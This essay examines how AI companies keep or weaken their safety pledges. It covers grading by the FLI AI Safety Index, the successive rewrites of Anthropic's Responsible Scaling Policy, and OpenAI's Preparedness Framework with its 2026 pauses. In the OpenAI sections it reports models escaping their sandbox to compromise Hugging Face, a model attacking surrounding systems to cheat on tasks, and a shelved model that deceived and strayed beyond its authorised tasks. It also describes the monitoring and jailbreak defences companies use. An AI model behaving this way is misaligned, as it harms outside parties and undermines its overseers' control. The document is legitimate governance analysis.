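Small differences in the overall grade mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, missing a C+ by 0.02 points. With six domains and at most seven reviewers, a company loses at least 0.02 points if one reviewer grades it a full letter lower in one domain. The institute also added two indicators and one reviewer between the editions.

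The overall grade mixes promises with practice, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether companies keep their word. Anthropic has the best grade for safety frameworks in the same report that urges it to reverse its "walk-back" on pausing, and Anthropic's overall grade hasn't changed since the previous edition. Companies can also improve their grade for information sharing by signing the European Union's code of practice, endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, or answering the institute's survey. These actions indicate a company's attitude, but they don't show that it kept an earlier promise.

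The scores for separate domains are more useful. Meta did better on its published framework than on testing or current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had published no framework, did better than Meta on current harms. That domain relies heavily on benchmarks, which the institute itself regards as a minimum rather than a full picture. Still, these results are a reason not to judge a company's conduct by the quality of its documents.

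The reviewers' sharpest finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" when their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases citing what competitors might do. The panel said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The finding inspired Axios' headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

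The institute found that four companies weakened their pledges, but its recommendations to them vary. It asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes to pause commitments, while its main recommendations for OpenAI and Meta do not mention pausing. OpenAI's competitor clause and Meta's new response to high-risk models do support including both companies in the finding. But the four companies' edits differ considerably in what they permit, so the finding does not show that they all made the same decision.

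The finding also does not show that any of the four companies skipped a pause it had promised. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, goes further than the finding in a comment on the institute's website, saying that companies are now planning to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. But a company can have a competitor clause without planning to use it.

The Index also concluded that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This divergence is evidence about strategy, though a company can lobby against a safety law and still keep every voluntary pledge.

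A different panel might have given different grades. In 2023, the institute called for a pause on training the most powerful models, and several reviewers are publicly committed to reducing extreme risks from AI. Sneha Revanur leads a group that campaigns for regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction. The institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of A's and F's. A shared outlook probably affects how harshly the panel grades existential safety, in which no company got more than a D+. It matters much less for the finding on pause pledges, because readers can compare the documents themselves.

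The choice of criteria affects some companies more than others. In its *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the institute noted that self-governance and information-sharing are far less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. The 2026 edition gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to read alongside the evidence. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the grades a less direct measure of whether companies keep their promises. The institute says that Z.ai's rating largely reflects the rules the company operates under, which are legal requirements rather than voluntary pledges.

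### Whether tracking discourages promises

AI Lab Watch, a project of the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, has a useful page that collects AI companies' commitments, but the Future of Life Institute says the site was last updated in September 2025, before the 2026 revisions. Stein-Perlman later doubted the value of this kind of tracking. It can penalize companies for making promises, since a company that has made none cannot break one, and it can reward vague promises because they are easy to keep.

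The White House scorecard has examples of both problems. Apple signed the commitments and came last of sixteen companies, while xAI never signed and so was not scored. Eleven companies earned the point for the vague commitment to "protecting children", but only two earned the one for testing that covered a specific list of risks.

Vague wording does not always help the company. "Empowering trust and safety teams" is about as vague as "protecting children", yet only two companies met the standard the researchers devised for it. When a promise has no clear standard, the scorer has to supply one, and the company cannot know in advance how strict it will be.

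It is unclear how much tracking deters companies from making promises. Companies have continued to sign joint pledges. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by December 2025, and six signed the accord with President Trump in September 2026. If tracking has an effect, it is more likely to be on wording, with companies making promises too vague for anyone to show that they were broken. Fear of legal liability would also lead to vague wording, so a trend toward vagueness would not prove that scorecards caused it.

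A scorecard can reduce the penalty for making promises by also grading companies that have made none. The AI Safety Index does this by applying the same standards to every company, and it gave xAI an F. But a grade given this way no longer measures whether a company kept its promises. A scorecard could avoid this trade-off by reporting separately how much each company has promised and how much of that it has done.

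Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, so that scorers no longer have to invent the standard. They also recommend tailoring commitments to each company's work, because it makes little sense to ask a company that mostly does not develop models to secure model weights. The White House did some of this in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations to suit their platforms.

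They also recommend that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what they have done and whether they would have done it without the pledge. This would address the two main weaknesses of their own scorecard, which cannot distinguish silence from inaction or show that a pledge had any effect. Readers would still have to trust the company's account. The Future of Life Institute, which also has to assume that official reports are truthful, recommends independent audits for some companies and thresholds that outsiders can measure.

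Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that several supporters of voluntary pledges considered the commitments a good first step, because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in action. If pledges are prototypes for laws, a low score can be useful even when the company has done nothing wrong. It may identify wording that legislators should not copy, though this helps only if they eventually write a law.

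Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's page for tracking its voluntary commitments, which matched each pledge to the company's actions, as an example of good reporting. The White House pledge disappeared from that page in March 2025. Progress reports would be more dependable if companies also filed them with the government or another body that keeps its own copies.

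## Case history: Anthropic's promise to pause

Of the four companies that the AI Safety Index faulted for weakening their pause commitments, Anthropic has the fullest public record. It was the first AI company to publish a safety framework, it keeps the old versions online, and it explained its biggest change at length. The framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has had nine versions since September 2023. When Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's web page on 2 December 2026, the newest was version 3.4, from July.

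### How thresholds implied a pause

Anthropic built the policy on if-then promises. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place. The ASL-3 safeguards mainly address people with modest resources who want help making chemical or biological weapons. They include software that blocks dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

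Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, except with measures in place that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". If a model was about to reach a capability threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could keep this promise only by finishing the safeguards first or by pausing. Because the promise covered training as well as release, it was much more demanding than a promise to delay a launch. Restricting training matters because somebody can steal an unreleased model, or the company's own staff can misuse it.

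### The exception for competitors

The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, traced how that exception grew. In version 1.0, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", which would not have included a rival that was merely careless. Its example was "a clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, in a situation where AI would help with the defence.

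Version 2.0, from October 2024, had a much broader clause. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in that case it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. The clause no longer required an emergency or a malicious actor, so an ordinary competitor with a strong model and weaker safeguards could trigger it.

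The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes eleven notable changes in version 2.0, from the interval between tests to the duties of the officer who runs the policy, but does not mention the wider exception. The same entry says that the update maintained "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The wording of that commitment had not changed, but the footnote qualifying it had become far more important.

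### Changes before the first ASL-3 model

Version 2.0 also loosened some rules that Anthropic had just broken. In the October 2024 entry of the log on the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for between current models and a threshold. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, which seems fair. But version 2.0 extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic said that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet estimate the margin with confidence.

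In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. The company was then about two months from its first ASL-3 model, so the promise would soon have obliged it to define tests for ASL-4. Anthropic said that thresholds did not naturally come in levels and promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

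On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the range of people Anthropic had to protect its model weights from under ASL-3. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable insiders working for a government. Version 2.2 excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic was therefore no longer required to protect against a skilled engineer stealing a model for money, which the earlier standard had arguably covered.

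Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. It disclosed the change to the standard and called it a minor revision to a footnote. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

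The argument is reasonable, but it does not depend on anything that happened between October 2024, when Anthropic last clarified which attackers ASL-3 covered, and May 2025. Anthropic could have made it at the earlier date. A company will naturally notice flaws in its own standard when it checks its compliance before a launch, so the timing does not prove that Anthropic weakened the standard because it could not meet it. It does show that Anthropic could change the requirements instead of finishing the original safeguards or stopping.

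### Version 3.0, clause by clause

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026, and the new one no longer had the lower of the old policy's two thresholds for automating AI research. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written in its log that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross that threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
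|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards, subject to the exception for competitors | A promise to delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
| Security against theft by governments | A requirement at the higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one being a model that can fully replace an entry-level researcher | One threshold, a model that could fit two years of progress into one |
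| ASL-3 safeguards | In use since May 2025 | Anthropic will maintain or improve them, whatever its competitors do |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Public documents | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | A full public review, but only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models |

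Anthropic's new policy promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The promise does not cover a situation in which several companies have similarly capable models and one of them has weak safeguards, which Anthropic considers likely and describes in justifying the new policy.

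Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match competitors' better safeguards when it could adopt them at similar cost, but it did not commit to delaying a model to do so.

The change to security affects the old policy's most expensive requirement, the ASL-4 security standard. This standard corresponded roughly to Security Level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation, and would have protected model weights from state-level attackers. Version 3.0 lists this level only in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The same column includes protection against malicious employees with the highest level of access.

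Only one research threshold remains, roughly the higher of the previous two. At the lower one, Anthropic had promised to write an affirmative case, a document that identifies the risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Williams and Freund point out that this promise is gone. However, Anthropic had just published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, on the same day as its log entry, so it was already doing much of the work it no longer promised to do.

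Anthropic gave no reason in the new policy for removing radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund suggest that it may no longer expect them to lead to a catastrophe. The changelog for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement. Since May 2025, Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for its smaller revisions. It did not publish one for version 3.0, though the old and new texts are almost entirely different and a comparison would have been hard to use.

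Version 3.0 adds substantial requirements. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If it goes ahead with a model partly because competitors' models are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that elects board members. Version 3.0 thus replaces the earlier policy's promise to stop, which had an exception, with a procedure for going ahead when Anthropic believes that the risk from AI is high.

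The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates, such as starting "moonshot" research projects on security. Anthropic says these are public goals on which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". The requirement for outside review applies only if Anthropic concludes that a model has passed the research threshold and its own officers, board or trust judge that the public report leaves out important information.

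### The company's case and the critics' case

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. By his account, a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. He hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards sooner and give governments tested practices to write into law.

Karnofsky thinks the ASL-3 requirements changed what Anthropic did. Blocking jailbreaks took work from teams across the company, many of which had other priorities, and he doubts they would have done it without the policy. But Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the thresholds for the next levels within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to secure the weights against governments by then without stopping development, perhaps for years. In its announcement, Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that the highest security level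 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted the company's judgment about risk. Staff had a strong reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could force a years-long pause. He expected that a company that paused alone would look alarmist and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He does not rule out that pausing alone could be right one day, but he does not think anyone can specify the circumstances well enough to promise it in advance.

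Critics replied that Anthropic had allowed people to believe something else. One recalled more than a dozen times when employees had said the policy was binding, often in answer to complaints that Anthropic was speeding up the AI race. Others said people had made career decisions because of the promise. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its thresholds and safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the promise to pause. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, so the published texts are better evidence.

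### Was the promise ever unconditional?

Williams and Freund write that the exception made all of Anthropic's commitments "conditional in principle". That is right for version 2.0 and later but too strong for version 1.0. As they describe it, the first exception covered a reckless bad actor and an imminent catastrophe, so the promise had no exception for ordinary competition for its first thirteen months.

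Anthropic's own description supports the critics even for the later versions. In the introduction to version 3.0, the company writes that its previous policy committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description leaves out the footnote in version 2.0, but it suggests that Anthropic, when it wrote version 3.0, also understood the old policy as a promise to act alone. Williams and Freund note that Karnofsky, too, called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" the biggest change in version 3.0.

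The company's defenders have a stronger argument when they point out that Anthropic could always rewrite the policy and nobody outside the company could stop it. In that sense the promise was never unconditional, but the same is true of every voluntary pledge, so the argument would excuse breaking any of them. Anthropic also chose to call the policy a public commitment, when it could have described it as a plan that it might drop.

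To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to decide that a particular rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and then lobby the government for regulation. It never did this, and it removed the promise before the exception applied. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that a situation in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead "has not yet arisen", but that it wanted to prepare for one. The rewrite also changed the default. Under version 2.2, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival's were weak, whereas under version 3.0 it starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them only in certain circumstances.

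The date of the rewrite is misleading evidence of when Anthropic's strategy changed. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before the rewrite appeared and three months before Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment in version 2.2. The removal is strong evidence that by 2026 the company's leaders did not want an obligation to pause unilaterally, but much weaker evidence that they had wanted one until then.

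### A mixed verdict

Williams and Freund's analysis is useful because they changed their minds while writing it. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published it as Williams and Freund's own view. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, and they do not expect a worrying Risk Report to attract as much attention.

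Williams and Freund came to a more positive view by comparing Anthropic's options. The company could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own reasoning would have left it behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

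The comparison is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, which they already thought likely. For anyone who thought there was even a one in four chance of a pause, dropping the promise gives up something of value. Anthropic could also have added Risk Reports while keeping the old promise. Karnofsky objects that the company would then have had to argue in every report that it was below its thresholds or met the matching requirements, which would have made the reports less candid.

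Williams and Freund remain concerned that other companies might copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also argue that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should by its own logic campaign harder for regulation. They conclude that the effect of version 3.0 depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

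### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog for all four revisions, and most of the changes to oversight strengthened it.

Version 3.1, in April, partly addressed the complaints about pausing. Anthropic added that it remained free to stop training or releasing models in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The company said this had been true all along, and the addition is mainly a statement of intent.

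Version 3.2 followed four weeks later and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. The trust can now request a review of any Risk Report, even when the policy does not otherwise require one, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, where before it only had to consult the trust. These changes close part of the gap that Williams and Freund had criticised, since Anthropic's executives no longer control whether a review takes place.

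In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold is stricter in that it now includes damage comparable to that of COVID-19, not only damage "far beyond" it. But to meet it, a model now has to substitute for scarce world-class experts, where previously it only had to give significant help.

Version 3.4 also tightens some requirements and loosens others. Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, but it can show the complete report to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change weakens a safeguard from version 3.0, which relied on many employees seeing the full report and being able to object if the public version hid too much.

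Anthropic also revised the research threshold twice, in April and July. Under the current version, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Steady progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

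### Whether the replacements work

The outside reviews are the best test so far of whether Risk Reports can serve some of the old promise's purposes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend, that it had failed to detect. METR reviewed this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, mainly because their abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

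METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. For this review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data, and kept the right to redact non-public information from what METR published.

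The new system has produced more transparency than the old one did, and Anthropic allowed the reviews before it had declared that any model met the threshold that makes them compulsory. But the system is a weak restraint. METR found important parts of the company's argument inadequate, and the policy did not oblige Anthropic to stop or change anything as a result.

Anthropic's record on the Roadmap looks better. By April it had started its moonshot projects, which was an easy goal to meet. A harder goal, which Anthropic both set and assessed itself, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with reward programmes that had run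 from April to September.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a November 10 securities filing that it had met the research threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and had not observed the required acceleration in its current models. The declaration came four months after the last redefinition of the threshold, which counts against the suspicion that the company kept redefining it to avoid reaching it. It also fits Karnofsky's argument that a company will be more candid about a threshold when crossing it requires less of it. People generally understood the old policy to require the company, at the equivalent point, to have security against state attackers or else pause. The rewrite removed that requirement, and version 3.4 instead requires the company to carry out its planned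 safety projects and publish Risk Reports with outside review.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced that the company had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates at the time, and that its shares rose on the news.

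Within a year of version 3.0, Anthropic held back a model for safety while its rivals carried on, so the revision did not mean that it would never do this. The delay is still much smaller than what the old promise could have required. Under the old policy, training could have resumed only once adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3.4 sets no condition that Anthropic must meet before it resumes training in January, unless it has clear evidence that it is well ahead or that all its relevant competitors are safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for slowing down but described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

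## Case history: safety frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In September 2026, Anthropic was on the ninth version of its policy and OpenAI was on its second. OpenAI had rewritten nearly all of its policy in a single revision in April 2025, and first had to apply its strictest rules in the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also revised their frameworks. They loosened some of the rules that OpenAI loosened and did the opposite with others.

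### OpenAI's rule for releasing a model

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It rated each model before and after applying safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

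OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, 2025) has just two levels, High and Critical, both describing what a model can do without safeguards. Before release, a model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

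OpenAI's revised safety framework changed its release rule less than Goldman and Kahn (2025) implied in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. They reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, when it had previously ruled out anything above medium, but the meaning of "high" had changed. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards lowered its rating to medium, and OpenAI suggested that restricting the model to trusted users might be enough. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, disliked much of the revision but thought the rule for High models worked much as before.

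OpenAI did change how it would judge its safeguards. In 2023 it planned to rerun the same tests on the safeguarded model and see whether the rating fell. In 2025 it called this approach "flawed", with some reason, since a model that refuses a tester's questions may still answer someone with a good jailbreak. OpenAI now writes a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

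The reports are an improvement, but outsiders now have less to check. *Medium* was at least a defined level, whereas OpenAI decides case by case what "sufficiently" requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from the time of the revision, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance.

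Version 2 is blunter about Critical models than the previous version. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not write that standard in 2025, but said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

### Persuasion

OpenAI took persuasion seriously enough in 2023 to make it the first worked example in its safety framework. In the example, a new model is as persuasive as someone who could change the direction of a country. OpenAI responds by holding back the release until safeguards lower the risk, and by protecting the model from theft by groups such as those running foreign disinformation campaigns.

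Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no persuasion category, so no level of persuasive ability can block a release. When OpenAI announced the removal, it explained that the framework now covers only risks that meet five criteria, and that it judged persuasion did not qualify. The criteria include that the harm is severe and that it is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

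There is a reasonable case for replacing OpenAI's old rule on persuasion. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn said persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. But the old rule was meant to stop a release, and most of the measures that replaced it act on users after release. thezvi also disputed that the harm can be remedied, because people persuaded by a model may not want to undo it. That argument is strong for the superhuman persuasion OpenAI had called critical, but much weaker for a chatbot that writes good campaign leaflets.

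In 2023 OpenAI's old persuasion category included tests for deception and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information). Version 2 moves these tests to two new research categories, which OpenAI promises to study but for which it has set no High or Critical thresholds.

### The competitor clause

OpenAI's 2023 framework had no exception based on competitors' actions. Under version 2, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one area of risk if it rigorously confirms that another developer's system has High or Critical capability in that area and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

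OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version, describes the clause as a response to a rival that "releases a high-risk system". The framework itself also covers a rival that has developed such a system but not released it, which the announcement doesn't mention.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause showed that competitive pressure, "not safety", governs the company's decisions. The clause's conditions make it narrower than his criticism suggests. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment, so it cannot use the clause quietly without breaking the framework. The weakest condition is the promise to keep safeguards more protective than the other developer's, because almost any safeguards would meet it if that developer had almost none.

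### What the changelog left out

The changelog in version 2 lists twelve changes, including the competitor clause, the removal of persuasion and the end of yearly safety drills. A comparison of the two versions supports thezvi's warning not to rely on this list.

The omission that drew the most attention concerns fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a particular task. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, to find out the worst a model could do. Version 2 mentions such fine-tuning only as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

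Adler's summary that OpenAI no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models is slightly too strong. OpenAI still promises to test a version of each model that almost never refuses, which may require separate training. It must also reassess an existing model if letting customers fine-tune it means that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. These provisions are the best defence of the new text, since customers who cannot fine-tune a model cannot misuse it that way. They are less reassuring about theft, because someone who steals the weights can fine-tune them regardless of what OpenAI planned to release. The changelog describes this part of the framework as "more detail" on how OpenAI tests for capabilities, and does not indicate that a requirement had become narrower.

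At least four other changes are missing from both the changelog and the announcement:

- OpenAI had promised to repeat its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Version 2 has no such trigger. OpenAI chooses a point during development to test a model if its forecasts justify doing so.
- Independent auditors were to check the test results, at intervals that OpenAI would choose. Now outsiders test a model if OpenAI decides that it warrants deeper testing and when such testing is "available and feasible".
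- A model used to count as critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. It now has to be a superhuman research scientist, or to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running. As thezvi points out, about three generations could pass before OpenAI knew that the model had met the second test.
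- A model used to reach the critical level in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Now it need only do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

The last change makes the threshold easier to reach, so OpenAI strengthened the commitment without mentioning it. This counts against the idea that OpenAI used the changelog only to hide bad news. Whatever the motive, the changelog was a poor guide to the revision, because OpenAI also weakened three kinds of testing without saying so.

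### Astra and the 2026 pauses

The cybersecurity threshold was the first to matter. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in.

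The fullest account of what OpenAI stopped is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August. OpenAI had paused:

- the use of frontier models on its research computers for runs that could execute code or reach the internet, immediately after the break-in;
- reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release;
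- work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements;
- its largest planned reinforcement learning run, with no restart date.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and expand its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the monitoring as taking "a fifth of the machine". OpenAI estimated that it takes about 20% of the computing power used for the activity being monitored, which is a large amount but much less than a fifth of the company's total.

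According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. It is less clear how far its framework caused the pause. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and the framework did require action on a Critical model. But OpenAI's posts place the first pause immediately after the break-in and also link the two weeks without training to the break-in. Constantin reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated it. The embarrassing accident was probably at least as important as the framework's threshold in causing the pause.

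Whether OpenAI did everything the framework required is also debatable. Version 2 calls for a halt to further development until there is a Critical standard, but some Astra training continued under the stricter controls. OpenAI could answer that the halt applied only once it had established that Astra was Critical, and that it had the safeguards by then. It made that finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which also said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier.

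This reading fits the words, but it makes the halt much less demanding than it sounds, because a company that can delay the finding until its safeguards are ready never has to halt. OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model got this far, but it didn't. In August it promised only to "evolve" the framework, and on 28 September it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework that would codify the new practices. So OpenAI worked out what a Critical model required while developing one, and then judged for itself that Astra met the requirements.

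Some of the evidence OpenAI published is impressive. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But the framework gives no figure to compare these results with, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a 91.5% refusal rate, combined with further layers of protection, "sufficiently" minimises the risk.

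A later decision is better evidence that OpenAI had become more cautious. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly deceived more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI held itself to a stricter standard than the one it had published, because Version 2 has no pass mark for alignment tests and the company could probably have argued that the framework allowed the release.

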